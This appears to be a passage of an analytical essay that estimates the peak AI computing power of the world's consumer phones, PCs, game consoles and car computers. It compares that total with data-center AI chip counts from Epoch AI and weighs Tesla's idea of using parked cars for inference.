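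Not all 5G phones are fast, so this group needs another split. Apple has shipped around 225 million iPhones a year, and nearly all models since late 2020 have 5G. Allowing for some retired iPhones and adding the more expensive Android phones gives roughly 1.2 billion fast phones, half of the 5G group.

Shen and colleagues' table lists the iPhones of 2024 at 1.9 to 2.3 trillion FLOP/s and the best Android chips at 3.4 to 5.0 trillion, both in 32-bit. Many Android graphics processors run twice as fast in 16-bit, but Apple's do not, at least up to the A18 Pro. Phones from 2021 and 2022 are slower, so 2.5 trillion is a fair average for the fast group.

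Transsion, a Chinese company that sells cheap phones mainly in Africa and South Asia, is at the other end of the market. Its 2024 phones range from 0.05 to 0.67 trillion FLOP/s. Transsion accounted for 9 percent of that year's phones but, even by Shen and colleagues' figures, 1.4 percent of their computing power. Phones like these are common because many buyers can't afford anything else. According to the GSMA's connectivity report, an entry-level handset in low- and middle-income countries costs 16 percent of the average monthly income, and 48 percent for the poorest fifth of the population. About 16 percent of the world's mobile internet subscribers still use a 3G smartphone or a feature phone (a simple phone with few apps).

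The table shows billions of phones multiplied by trillions of 16-bit FLOP/s per phone. A billion times a trillion is 10^21, so the totals are in units of 10^21 FLOP/s.

| Tier | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent iPhones and Android flagships | 0.8 × 1.8 | 1.2 × 2.5 | 1.6 × 4.0 |
| Other 5G phones | 1.1 × 0.5 | 1.2 × 1.0 | 1.3 × 2.0 |
| 4G and older smartphones | 2.6 × 0.1 | 2.6 × 0.3 | 3.6 × 0.6 |
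| **Total (10^21 FLOP/s)** | **2.25** | **5.0** | **11.2** |

In the central case, the average phone runs at 1 trillion FLOP/s, less than half the speed of an iPhone 16 Pro. The fast phones make up a quarter of all phones and provide 60 percent of the throughput. The 2.6 billion oldest phones provide 16 percent, so an error of half a billion in their number would barely change the total for phones.

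Applying flagship speeds to every phone therefore greatly inflates the total. Giving all 5.0 billion phones the A18 Pro's 2.26 trillion FLOP/s results in 11.3 × 10^21, slightly more than the high case. *On Harnessing Idle Compute at the Edge for Foundation Model Training* (Xue, Madhyastha and colleagues, 2025) gives an even higher figure for mobile devices, 5 to 7 trillion. That range may be reasonable for the phones the paper proposes to use, but applying it to every phone in the world would give a total five to seven times too high.

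### Tablets

Ericsson's figure of 330 million combines tablets, laptops and mobile routers, and counts only devices with their own mobile subscription. It therefore excludes most tablets, which connect only by Wi-Fi.

Sales are therefore the best starting point, despite their problems. Manufacturers ship roughly 150 million tablets a year, so about 500 million are in use if each stays in use for a bit over three years, 800 million if for a little over five years, and 1.2 billion if for eight years. Tablets probably last longer than phones, since people carry them around less and have less reason to replace them.

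Tablets vary widely in speed. Apple's more expensive iPads have laptop chips, while the cheapest Android tablets are about as fast as the cheapest phones. If tablets average 0.5, 1.0 or 2.0 trillion FLOP/s, they add 0.25, 0.8 or 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP/s. Even the high estimate is a small part of the total, so a better tablet count isn't worth much effort.

### PCs with and without a graphics card

Microsoft has reported about 1.4 billion Windows devices in use each month. Macs, Chromebooks and Linux machines bring the total to perhaps 1.5 or 1.6 billion PCs. Many of these belong to employers, but the consumer fleet includes only devices in private use. The private share is a guess. The central case puts it at a little under 60 percent, or 900 million PCs, and the low and high cases assume 700 million and 1.2 billion.

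The number of these PCs with discrete graphics matters more. Discrete graphics means a separate graphics card or, in a laptop, a separate graphics chip. Other PCs have only an integrated GPU, which sits on the same chip as the CPU and shares its memory and power. Discrete graphics processors have their own fast memory and can draw far more power.

Jon Peddie Research, a firm that tracks graphics hardware, counted around 35 million desktop graphics cards shipped in 2024. Laptops with discrete graphics probably add about as many. If 70 million are sold each year and each is used for four to five years, there would be about 280 to 350 million machines. Some of those are in offices, and some cards went to cryptocurrency miners or small AI companies, who often put several in one machine. The central case is 250 million, with a range from 150 to 350 million.

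Among these cards, NVIDIA's RTX models and the newest ones from AMD and Intel have AI circuits, while older or very cheap cards do not. NVIDIA said in early 2024 that more than 100 million PCs had RTX graphics. The central case assumes 150 million cards with AI circuits and 100 million without.

Valve's Steam Hardware Survey is the best public source on which graphics cards people own. Valve runs the largest store for PC games and each month asks a sample of its users to share their PC's specifications. Mid-range cards such as the RTX 3060 and RTX 4060 have been near the top of the list in recent years, well ahead of the expensive ones. The survey is therefore useful for estimating the speed of a typical card, but not for estimating how many PCs have one, because Steam users play games and most PC owners don't buy a PC for that. A discrete graphics share of 80 percent would be normal on Steam,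 but the same share of all private PCs would be 720 million machines. At 70 million a year, selling that many would take ten years, even if none broke.

The RTX 4060 also shows how far an advertised speed can be from the one needed here. NVIDIA advertises 242 trillion "AI" operations per second for it. This is an 8-bit figure that assumes sparsity, so the dense 8-bit rate is 121 trillion. Going from 8 bits to 16 halves it again, to about 60 trillion. AI programs often multiply 16-bit numbers but keep the running sum in 32 bits, to avoid accumulating rounding errors. NVIDIA's consumer cards do this at half speed, which leaves 30 trillion:

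242 ÷ 2 ÷ 2 ÷ 2 ≈ 30

The H100's 16-bit rating of 989 trillion is for 32-bit sums, so the comparable figure is 30 trillion. The central case uses an average of 40 trillion for cards with AI circuits, because the top models are several times faster than an RTX 4060. The low case is 15 trillion, about what the RTX 4060 reaches using only its ordinary graphics circuits. The high case is 70 trillion, which allows for 16-bit sums and a larger share of expensive cards.

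Most integrated GPUs are slow by comparison. An office laptop from 2018 does less than 1 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit, and a good laptop from the early 2020s does 3 or 4 trillion. Some of the newest ones have AI circuits and are much faster, but few people own one yet. Below, in billions of machines times trillions of 16-bit FLOP/s:

| Type of PC | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete graphics with AI circuits | 0.10 × 15 | 0.15 × 40 | 0.22 × 70 |
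| Older or basic discrete graphics | 0.05 × 3 | 0.10 × 5 | 0.13 × 8 |
| Integrated graphics only | 0.55 × 0.7 | 0.65 × 1.5 | 0.85 × 4 |
| **Total (10^21 FLOP/s)** | **2.0** | **7.5** | **19.8** |
| Share of total in discrete graphics | 81% | 87% | 83% |

A minority of PCs seems to hold most PC computing power. In the central case, 28 percent of the machines have 87 percent of it. The other PCs would have to average 10 trillion FLOP/s, instead of 1.5 trillion, to match that combined total.

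The three cases are a weak test of this, though, because each moves both groups in the same direction. A harder test is to combine the low case for discrete graphics (1.65 × 10^21) with the central or high case for integrated graphics. The cards still have 63 percent with the central case, but only 33 percent with the high one. This last combination is unlikely for now, because it requires few graphics cards, software that doesn't use their AI circuits, and integrated GPUs much faster than most of today's. It will become more likely as people replace old laptops with ones that have AI circuits.

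Laptop speeds need the same care as phone speeds. In the paper on idle computing, Xue and colleagues say that laptops such as those with Apple's M3 Pro chip provide up to 27 trillion FLOP/s, but that seems to be the figure for a different chip. Their other paper gives 53 trillion 16-bit FLOP/s for the M2 Ultra, which is almost exactly twice as much, although the M2 Ultra has about four times as many graphics cores as the M3 Pro. That paper also uses the M2 Ultra for "the laptop case", even though Apple sells the chip only in desktop computers, at prices few households would pay. If 27 trillion FLOP/s were typical of PCs without a graphics card, those machines would have nearly three times as much throughput as all the graphics cards in the central case.

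The same passage compares the M2 Ultra with an H100, which it rates at 267 trillion operations per second, and concludes that the H100 has five times the computing capability. The 267 trillion figure seems to leave out the Tensor Cores. With them, the H100 reaches 989 trillion, which makes it 19 times as fast as the M2 Ultra. Both H100 figures are for 16-bit arithmetic, so checking the number format wouldn't have caught the problem.

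### A check against measured speeds

Peak speeds might exaggerate the lead of graphics cards if real programs can't keep all of the cards' circuits busy. In a small experiment that helps to judge this, Xue and colleagues trained OPT-125m, a small language model with 125 million parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), on three machines. Each did 100 training steps, with 16 texts of 512 tokens (word fragments) per step. A phone with a Snapdragon 888, a flagship chip from 2021, took 3,510 seconds. A MacBook Pro with an M2 Pro took 480 seconds, and an NVIDIA A5000, a workstation card also used in data centers, took 250.

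A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter and token, which makes it possible to estimate the speeds:

100 × 16 × 512 = 819,200 tokens

819,200 × 125 million × 6 ≈ 6.1 × 10^14 FLOP

| Machine | Time | Power | Estimated sustained speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone (Snapdragon 888) | 3,510 s | 10 W | 0.17 trillion FLOP/s |
| Laptop (M2 Pro) | 480 s | 15 W | 1.3 trillion FLOP/s |
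| Graphics card (A5000) | 250 s | 220 W | 2.5 trillion FLOP/s |

The A5000 card was 14 times as fast as the phone. Its AI circuits have a theoretical peak of about 111 trillion 16-bit FLOP/s, and the phone's GPU has a peak of perhaps 3.4 trillion, a ratio of more than 30. The model was probably too small to use the card's full capacity. A larger one might have widened the gap, but it wouldn't have fit on the phone.

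Graphics cards may lose about half of their advantage on small jobs. Halving their throughput in the central case would still leave them with 77 percent of the PC total. The laptop's result is more awkward, since it ran at half the card's speed. But it was a fairly expensive laptop, and most PCs without a graphics card are much slower.

All three machines also ran far below their peak. The card reached about 2 percent of its 16-bit peak and the phone about 5 percent. These results come from one small model and one piece of software, and better software would surely raise them. Still, the fleet's sustained throughput would be well below these peak totals.

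### NPUs

The tables leave out NPUs, which need a line of their own because their ratings are in 8-bit operations.

The iPhone 16 Pro's NPU has a rating of 35 trillion operations per second, which might be twice what it really delivers, and older phones have slower ones. Using the same tiers as before, the central case assumes 15 trillion for the 1.2 billion fast phones and 3 trillion for the other 1.2 billion 5G phones. It adds 400 million tablets and PCs with an NPU, at 12 trillion each. In units of 10^21 operations per second:

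1.2 × 15 + 1.2 × 3 + 0.4 × 12 ≈ 26

The low case is about 8 × 10^21 operations per second. It assumes 8 trillion for each of 800 million fast phones, 6 trillion for each of 200 million tablets and PCs, and nothing for other phones. The high case is about 73 × 10^21. It assumes 30 trillion for each of 1.6 billion fast phones, 8 trillion for each of 1.3 billion other 5G phones, and 25 trillion for each of 600 million tablets and PCs. The range is wide because NPU ratings have risen so quickly that the average depends heavily on the age of the devices.

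The 26 × 10^21 should not be added to the GPU totals, even after converting both to the same number format, because a phone's NPU and GPU are on the same chip. They share memory and a power budget, which was about 10 watts for the phone in Xue and colleagues' experiment. If both run at once, each gets a smaller share of the memory and power, and the phone heats up faster. A phone therefore does a given job at roughly the speed of whichever processor suits that job better. Unlike a phone's processors, a desktop graphics card has its own memory and power, and its AI circuits are already in the total.

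Errors in the device count and in the speed per device multiply. For example, multiplying Ericsson's 7.47 billion smartphone subscriptions by the 35 trillion operations per second of an iPhone 16 Pro's NPU gives 2.6 × 10^23 operations per second for the world's phones. Both inputs are published figures, but the result is 52 times the central case for phones.

### The total

In units of 10^21 16-bit FLOP/s, at peak:

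| Class | Devices, central case | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phones | 5.0 billion | 2.25 | 5.0 | 11.2 |
| Tablets | 0.8 billion | 0.25 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| PCs with integrated graphics only | 0.65 billion | 0.4 | 1.0 | 3.4 |
| PCs with discrete graphics | 0.25 billion | 1.65 | 6.5 | 16.4 |
| **Total** | **6.7 billion** | **4.5** | **13.3** | **33.4** |
| NPUs, in 8-bit operations (do not add) | 2.8 billion | 8 | 26 | 73 |

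The central total equals the 16-bit peak of about 13 million H100s, with a range of about 5 to 34 million. PCs with discrete graphics are less than 4 percent of the devices but have almost half of the throughput. DeLong's remark about pockets and desks therefore needs some adjusting for consumer devices, because by the central estimates the 250 million PCs with a graphics card have more computing power than all the phones. The phones could still be ahead, since the ranges overlap a great deal.

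The total is more sensitive to the assumptions about discrete graphics cards than to those about phones. Moving graphics cards from their low to their high case, with everything else at its central value, raises the total from 8.4 to 23.2 × 10^21. The same change for phones raises it from 10.5 to 19.4 × 10^21. Much of the range for graphics cards comes from the assumed speed per card, which depends on the mix of models and on whether software uses the AI circuits. A count of graphics cards in private use, broken down by model, would improve the estimate more than any further work on the number of phones.

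## Counting game consoles and vehicles

Game consoles are the easiest part of the consumer fleet to estimate, because a handful of models make up nearly all of it and every unit of a model has the same chip. Vehicles are harder. A few types of computer also provide most of their computing power, but the makers publish less about them. Tesla, for example, doesn't seem to have published an official speed for the computer in its current cars.

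### Consoles sold and consoles in use

Sony had shipped 97.9 million PlayStation 5s by the end of September 2026, according to Gematsu's *PS5 shipments top 97.9 million, Marvel’s Wolverine tops 2.4 million* (2026). Nintendo had sold 26.35 million Switch 2s and 157.20 million original Switches by the same date, according to Gematsu's *Switch 2 worldwide sales top 26.35 million, Switch tops 157.20 million* (2026).

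Microsoft doesn't publish regular sales figures for the Xbox. GamingBolt's *Xbox Series X/S Sold More Than 12 Million Units* cites an estimate of 34.1 million Xbox Series consoles by the end of 2025 from VGChartz, a site that tracks game sales. Another route starts from the games publisher Take-Two, which gives investors a total for all current consoles. Users of VGChartz's forum argued about that total in *Xbox Series sold almost 34.7M by 2.05.2026*. One of them took 138 million consoles, subtracted the PS5s and Switch 2s shipped by then, and concluded that Microsoft must have sold fewer than 30 million. The reply was that Take-Two's total covers consoles customers have bought, while Sony's and Nintendo's figures cover consoles shipped to shops. Using VGChartz's estimates of consoles bought changes the answer:

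138 − 92.2 − 17.3 = 28.5 million (shipped)

138 − 89.4 − 15.6 = 33.0 million (bought)

The second subtraction is more consistent, though it depends on VGChartz's estimates. The central case uses 31 million to allow for some broken machines.

It is hard to know how many people still use the older models. Sony Interactive Entertainment's *PlayStation® Hardware* lists more than 117 million PS4s shipped, and Tech4Gamers' *Xbox Series X|S Consoles Reportedly Sold Over 21 Million Units* cites a Microsoft presentation that gave a figure of 58 million for the Xbox One. Adding the original Switch brings the total to 332 million older consoles sold.

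Counts of active users can roughly correct shipment totals. Sony reports 127 million monthly PlayStation accounts. Centrum.cz's *PS5 se blíží ke 100 milionům, ale Sony má důvod k obavám* (2026) points out that not all of these belong to PS5 owners. If 90 million PS5s are in use with one account each, 37 million accounts are left for the PS4, less than a third of the number of PS4s shipped. This estimate is crude because some consoles have several accounts and some never go online. A chart in Nintendo (2026) shows what appear to be yearly players, whose number has leveled off at 130 million, although Nintendo has sold 184 million Switches across both generations.

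### The speed of a console

The PS5's graphics processor has 2,304 arithmetic units running at up to 2.23 GHz, so the calculation is the same as for the iPhone:

2,304 × 2.23 billion × 2 ≈ 10.3 trillion FLOP/s

That is the chip's speed in 32-bit arithmetic. It runs twice as fast in 16-bit, at 20.6 trillion operations per second, about nine times the speed of an iPhone 16 Pro's GPU. By the same calculation, the Xbox Series X reaches 24 trillion in 16-bit and the cheaper Series S reaches 8 trillion. Microsoft doesn't publish how many of each it has sold, so the central case uses an average of 15 trillion.

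Among the new models, the estimate for the Switch 2 is the least certain. Its NVIDIA chip does about 3 trillion FLOP/s with its ordinary graphics circuits when the console is connected to a television, and a little over half that in handheld mode. Its AI circuits might raise this to 12 or even 25 trillion FLOP/s at 16-bit precision, but Nintendo gives no figure. The number of PS5 Pros, a faster version of the PS5 released in 2024, is also a guess, because Sony includes them in its PS5 total.

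The table shows millions of consoles multiplied by trillions of 16-bit FLOP/s per console:

| Console | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| PS5 | 77 × 20.6 | 84 × 20.6 | 88 × 20.6 |
| PS5 Pro | 3 × 33 | 6 × 33 | 10 × 33 |
| Xbox Series X and S | 27 × 13 | 31 × 15 | 35 × 17 |
| Switch 2 | 24 × 3 | 25 × 12 | 26 × 25 |
| PS4 | 20 × 1.8 | 35 × 3 | 45 × 3.5 |
| Xbox One | 8 × 1.3 | 15 × 2 | 30 × 2.5 |
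| Switch | 60 × 0.4 | 90 × 0.8 | 110 × 0.8 |
| **Total (10^21 FLOP/s)** | **2.2** | **2.9** | **3.7** |

The high case is only 1.7 times the low one, compared with 5 times for phones and 10 times for PCs with discrete graphics. Nearly two thirds of the total comes from the PS5, whose speed and sales are well documented.

Older consoles greatly lower the average speed but add little to the total. In the central case, the new consoles average about 18 trillion FLOP/s. Including 140 million older ones lowers the average to 10 trillion, but they supply only 7 percent of the throughput. Multiplying all 490 million consoles sold by the speed of a PS5 would overstate the total at 10.1 × 10^21 FLOP/s, 3.5 times the central estimate. The PS3, once popular for volunteer computing, can be left out because all 87.4 million would add only about 1 percent even if they still worked.

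Adding consoles raises the consumer fleet's 16-bit total from 13.3 to 16.2 × 10^21 FLOP/s, with a range of 6.7 to 37.1 × 10^21. Consoles make up 18 percent of the central total. Their share was 25 percent in Hilbert and López's inventory for 2007, but that inventory used a different unit and included company servers.

The PS5 Pro matters much more in the 8-bit count. Sony rates it at 300 trillion 8-bit operations per second, because it has circuits for a neural network that sharpens the picture. At that speed, 6 million PS5 Pros have slightly more throughput than 84 million ordinary PS5s at their 16-bit rate. Microsoft rates the Series X at 49 trillion 8-bit operations per second, and the Switch 2 may reach about 25 trillion. All consoles together come to roughly 2.7 million H100e, with a range of 1.7 to 3.9 million across the three cases. Much of that range comes from uncertainty about the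 number of PS5 Pros, which only Sony knows.

### Cars with an AI computer

Most of the world's cars have no computer worth counting in these estimates. The others use theirs to run neural networks on camera images for lane keeping, parking or more advanced automated driving. Tesla controls more of these cars than any other company.

Tesla's Hardware 3, also called AI3, went into cars built between 2019 and early 2023, and about 4 million cars have it, according to Teslarati's *Tesla’s AI Chief just hinted at something big for FSD v14 lite*. Tesla claims 144 trillion 8-bit operations per second for the whole computer. This is easy to check, because Tesla described the design in detail in 2019. Each accelerator is a grid of 96 by 96 multipliers running at 2 GHz:

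96 × 96 × 2 × 2 billion ≈ 36.9 trillion

Each computer has two chips with two accelerators each, for a total of 147 trillion operations per second. The second chip was partly meant as a backup, though, and if it only repeats the first one's work, the useful speed is half that.

For the newer Hardware 4, or AI4, there are only unofficial figures. TeslaMagz and *Elon Unveils Digital Optimus*, published by the Tesla accessory seller BASENOR, both give 100 to 150 trillion operations per second and 20 CPU cores. That speed is probably for one of the computer's two chips, since otherwise AI4 would be only about as fast as its predecessor, Hardware 3. An independent teardown in 2023 reported three accelerators per chip, running at 2.2 GHz. If they are the same size as Hardware 3's, each chip reaches about 122 trillion operations per second and the whole computer about 240 trillion.

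Tesla has delivered between 1.6 and 1.8 million cars a year since 2023, so around 5 million AI4 cars should be on the road. The central estimate for both generations is then:

4 million × 144 trillion + 5 million × 240 trillion ≈ 1.8 × 10^21 operations per second

That equals about 900,000 H100e. Tesla's own data centers had 120,000 H100e in September 2025, according to 42HOW's *Tesla's AI Advancements* (2025). On paper, Tesla's customers therefore own several times as much AI hardware as those data centers had.

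The count is much less reliable for other carmakers. Many Chinese brands, including NIO, Li Auto and XPeng, have used NVIDIA's Orin, and some cars have two or four of these chips, so counting chips makes more sense than counting cars. NVIDIA advertises 254 trillion operations per second for Orin and about 1,000 trillion for its successor, Thor. Both ratings appear to include sparsity, as NVIDIA's specifications for the robotics versions do, so the table uses half of each. NIO and XPeng have since designed their own chips, and Huawei and Horizon Robotics sell theirs to several brands. XPeng claims 750 trillion for its chip, while many of Horizon's are closer to 100 trillion. The number of chips in use is a rough assumption in all of these rows.

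| Computer | Basis of the speed | Millions × trillions, low | Central | High | H100e, central |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla Hardware 3 | vendor's claim | 3.5 × 72 | 4 × 144 | 4 × 144 | 290,000 |
| Tesla AI4 | unofficial | 4.5 × 100 | 5 × 240 | 5.5 × 300 | 610,000 |
| NVIDIA Orin | half of vendor's claim | 4 × 127 | 7 × 127 | 10 × 127 | 450,000 |
| NVIDIA Thor | half of vendor's claim | 0.3 × 500 | 0.7 × 500 | 1.5 × 500 | 180,000 |
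| Chinese chips | vendors' claims, reduced | 3 × 80 | 5 × 150 | 8 × 300 | 380,000 |
| **Total (10^21 operations/s)** | | **1.6** | **3.8** | **6.6** | **1.9 million** |

The total ranges from 0.8 to 3.4 million H100e. Tesla accounts for almost half of the central total, but its share could be much smaller if Chinese chips are as common and fast as in the high case. The table leaves out simple driver-assistance chips such as Mobileye's, which are in far more cars but often do only a few trillion operations per second. A hundred million of those chips at 3 trillion each would add 0.3 × 10^21 operations per second.

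The vehicle total is in 8-bit operations, so it should be added to the NPU total, where it modestly raises the central estimate of 26 × 10^21.

### Elon Musk's parked cars

Musk has suggested several times that Tesla could use its customers' parked cars to run AI models. He compared the idea to Amazon's cloud business on an earnings call in April 2024, and raised it again in October 2025 while discussing AI5, the planned successor to the AI4 chip. He wondered whether AI5 "might almost be too much intelligence for a car", as PC Gamer reports, and said that idle cars could form "a giant distributed inference fleet".

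EVXL's *Tesla’s Parked Fleet as Global AI Network* (2025) has the fullest version of his numbers. Musk spoke of tens of millions of cars, or at some point 100 million, each with about a kilowatt of inference hardware:

100 million cars × 1 kW = 100 GW

He presented this as a possible future. Today's fleet is far from it on both counts. Tesla has about 9 million cars with Hardware 3 or AI4, and at 1.7 million new cars a year it would need more than 50 years to reach 100 million, even if nobody ever scrapped one. The computers also use much less than a kilowatt. Tesla gave 72 watts for Hardware 3. AI4 has no official figure, but 150 watts is a reasonable guess:

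4 million × 72 W + 5 million × 150 W ≈ 1 GW

The fleet has about a hundredth of the power Musk described, because it has roughly a tenth of the cars and each car has roughly a tenth of the power.

Gigawatts measure electrical power, so the amount of computing 100 GW would provide depends on the chips' efficiency. Hardware 3 does about 2 trillion 8-bit operations per second for each watt, AI4 perhaps 1.6 trillion, and an H100, which draws up to 700 watts, about 2.8 trillion. Depending on which of these chips the ones in future cars resemble, 100 GW could equal 80 to 140 million H100e, compared with 15 million for the world's AI chips in January 2026.

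Better chips would increase throughput without changing the power. PC Gamer repeats a claim that AI5 is up to 40 times faster than AI4. At 40 times the speed, each car would provide almost 5 H100e, and about 3 million cars would match those 15 million H100e. The 40-fold speedup may apply only to some operations, since chipmakers can usually find one on which a new chip is much faster. Even so, the possible gain makes the proposal's throughput more interesting than its number of gigawatts.

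### Would cars make good servers?

Musk's best argument is that owners have already paid for much of what a data center needs, including "cooling and power conversion", which he says are "taken care of". An electric car has a liquid cooling system and equipment that converts grid power to the voltages its electronics need, and it is often parked next to a charger.

A kilowatt is also a small load for such a car. Teslarati's *Tesla Model 3 and Model Y can now do what only Cybertruck* describes a feature from October 2026 that lets newer cars, together with a Tesla home battery, back up a house during a power cut. Tesla says the car adds more than two days of backup power for a home using 30 kWh a day, which is an average of 1.25 kW, slightly more than Musk's kilowatt. Away from a charger, running inference would reduce the car's range. Ten hours at 1 kW would use 10 kWh, enough to drive roughly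 60 kilometers.

Tesla can also send the same program to millions of cars overnight, which nobody can do with the world's PCs. But its cars with Hardware 3 stayed on version 12.6 of the self-driving software from early 2025 until June 2026, when Tesla began giving some of them a reduced version 14. Fitting a model made for AI4 onto the older chip evidently took a lot of work, even though that chip was designed only for driving. Language models would presumably take more, because their weights have to fit in memory that Tesla chose to process camera images.

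Memory bandwidth may be less of a problem. BASENOR lists about 384 gigabytes per second for AI4, which is 11 percent of an H100's bandwidth, and AI4's arithmetic speed is about 12 percent of an H100's. If those unofficial numbers are right, the two chips have about the same ratio of memory bandwidth to arithmetic speed.

The connection a car needs depends on the task. A car that runs a whole model on its own only has to receive questions and send back answers, which a mobile network can handle. Splitting a model among several cars would be much harder, because they would have to exchange data constantly. Tesla is putting Starlink satellite terminals in its Cybercab robotaxi, and Teslarati reports that they are for Tesla's own link to the car, not for passengers. Private cars mostly depend on a mobile signal or the owner's Wi-Fi, and neither is reliable in an underground garage.

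Wear on the computer and battery may be a more awkward problem. According to EVXL, the average car is parked 95 percent of the time, so a computer that worked around the clock would run 20 times as many hours as one that works only while driving. Tesla's battery warranty is limited by years and miles, and inference on battery power would age the battery without adding miles. Tesla would have to cover that wear, or owners would want compensation for it.

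Owners would also have to agree, and probably be paid for the electricity, and nobody knows how many would. 42HOW reports that owners of about 12 percent of Tesla's fleet paid for its self-driving software in late 2025. If the same share of AI4 owners joined, they would add 600,000 cars and about 73,000 H100e, less than Tesla already had in its own data centers. A decent payment might attract many more owners than that, since they have to pay for the self-driving software. Companies with private data would also object to having it processed in other people's cars.

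### From parked cars to boxes

Tesla's most concrete step came in March 2026, when Musk announced Digital Optimus, a joint project with his AI company xAI. The software is supposed to do office work by watching a computer screen and operating the mouse and keyboard. According to Electrek (2026), xAI's model Grok does the slower planning, while a Tesla model on an AI4 chip reacts to the last five seconds of video. Musk said Digital Optimus would work on all cars with AI4, and that Tesla was also deploying millions of dedicated units at its Supercharger stations (Jain, 2026, *Elon Musk Says 'Digital Optimus' Works On All Tesla Cars*). BASENOR's *Tesla & xAI's Digital Optimus* reported at the time that the launch was about six months away.

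The dedicated units make more sense than the cars. Tesla owns the site, so it doesn't need car owners' consent or have to make promises about their batteries, and it can install a network cable. The chip is also cheap. Musk priced AI4 at $650, which is about $5,400 per H100e if that buys the whole computer and twice as much if it buys only one chip. An H100 cost about $25,000 to $30,000. Memory, casing and networking would reduce the difference.

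By July, Musk was describing a "Megapod", a box that combines ordinary servers with AI4 computers. BASENOR's *Tesla's 'Megapod' Turns Superchargers Into AI Compute Nodes* says Megapods could use some of the roughly 7 GW of grid capacity at Superchargers when few cars are charging. They would still run distributed inference on car chips, but those chips wouldn't be in customers' cars and so wouldn't count toward the consumer fleet.

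Neither version seems to have made much progress. *Elon Musk, SpaceX'in yapay zeka yarışında geride kaldığını itiraf etti* (DonanımHaber, November 2026), citing the New York Times, reported that SpaceX, which now runs Musk's AI business, had moved resources from Digital Optimus to other work. It is also unclear whether Tesla will upgrade its older cars. Musk admitted in early 2026 that Hardware 3 can't drive unsupervised, and Tesla has offered trade-in discounts and talked of retrofits. *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla passed over a popular question about those upgrades on its October call. Replacing all 4 million Hardware 3 computers with AI4 would add about 190,000 H100e.

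## Comparing the total with data centers

The consumer fleet's peak 16-bit throughput equals that of about 16 million H100s. The data-center total is also an estimate, and it grows so fast that a figure from six months ago can be badly out of date.

### From revenue to chips

Chipmakers rarely publish how many AI chips they sell, so Epoch AI works backwards from their revenue. NVIDIA reports its data-center revenue every quarter. Epoch takes the part that comes from processors, divides it among chip models using the company's comments to investors, and divides each share by an estimated price. Epoch AI's figures for one chip, the B200, in the first quarter of 2025 fit together like this:

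$19.3 billion ÷ $37,000 per chip ≈ 521,000 chips

521,000 chips × 2.53 H100e per chip ≈ 1.32 million H100e

The price is the least reliable part of the estimate, because large buyers negotiate their own prices and NVIDIA often sells the B200 inside complete servers. Epoch's 90 percent interval for that quarter is 444,000 to 609,000 chips.

NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has given figures that allow a check. He said the company had shipped 4 million chips of the H100's generation and 3 million of the B200's by October 2025, not counting China. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million. The newer chips are about 2.5 times as fast, so the shortfall matters more than the excess:

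0.46 million × 2.53 − 0.3 million ≈ 0.9 million H100e

If Huang's round numbers are exact, Epoch's total is about 0.9 million H100e too low, which is a small error for this kind of estimate.

The evidence for other companies is weaker. For Google's TPUs, Epoch AI estimates what Google pays Broadcom to handle production and divides that by a chip price estimated from production costs. For Huawei, it relies on outside analysts. Epoch AI is least confident about Amazon's chips. Most of the 90 percent intervals it gives span a factor of about two, or 1.5 times in either direction from the estimate. The count doesn't include consumer devices.

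### 15, 16 or 20 million

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* gives the total as more than 15 million H100 equivalents (H100e), the figure that circulated in January 2026. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026) gives about 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 and about 16 million in operation.

These figures are compatible. The January data for NVIDIA stopped in late October 2025. The medians in Epoch AI's quarterly table add up to 6.9 million H100e by the end of 2024 and 16.5 million by the end of September 2025. The last months of the year bring the total to roughly 20 million. The 16 million figure allows for installation time. If chips start work one quarter after they are sold, those in operation at the end of December were sold by the end of September. With a delay of two quarters, only 12 million were in operation.

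There doesn't seem to be a published world total for late 2026, but two growth rates give similar answers. Applying the 2.6-fold yearly growth in 8-bit capacity that Epoch AI found to the year up to September 2026 gives:

16.5 million × 2.6 ≈ 43 million H100e

Epoch AI also finds that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold per year since 2024, or 26 percent per quarter. Starting from the 3.89 million H100e sold in the third quarter of 2025, the next four quarters add:

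16.5 + 4.9 + 6.2 + 7.7 + 9.7 ≈ 45 million H100e

A reasonable guess is therefore about 44 million H100e sold by the end of September 2026, with perhaps 35 million in operation. This fits one piece of actual data from Epoch AI, which reports that Broadcom shipped 2 million H100e of TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, about 2.5 times as much as in the same quarter of 2025. The 2026 shipments roughly equal the central estimate for all the AI computers in the world's private cars.

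Epoch AI estimates that running all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 at full power would take about 30 GW, close to New York State's peak demand. The chips alone account for 12 GW, and Epoch multiplies that by 2.5 to cover servers, networking, cooling and other equipment.

The consumer fleet would need far more. Suppose a phone or tablet draws 7 watts at full load, a PC without a graphics card 30, a PC with one 250, and a large console 200:

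5.8 billion × 7 W + 0.65 billion × 30 W + 0.25 billion × 250 W + 0.12 billion × 200 W ≈ 150 GW

These wattages are guesses, but the total would have to be wrong by a factor of five to match the data centers.

### Who uses the chips

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing capacity five leading AI developers used in December 2025, whether they owned or rented it. The last column compares each median with the 16 million H100e in operation.

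| Developer | Median, H100e | 90% interval, H100e | Share of operating chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | 4% |

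The OpenAI figure is unusually well supported because the company disclosed how much electrical power its data centers had at the end of each year: 0.2 GW in 2023, 0.6 GW in 2024 and 1.9 GW in 2025. Google's and Meta's shares are harder to estimate because both companies also use their chips for other work, such as choosing which posts and ads to show.

Together the five used about 6.1 million H100e, or 38 percent of the chips in operation. The rest went to smaller developers, recommendation systems, and image and video models, among other uses. Ownership is more concentrated than use, with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owning 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity in late 2025, according to Epoch AI.

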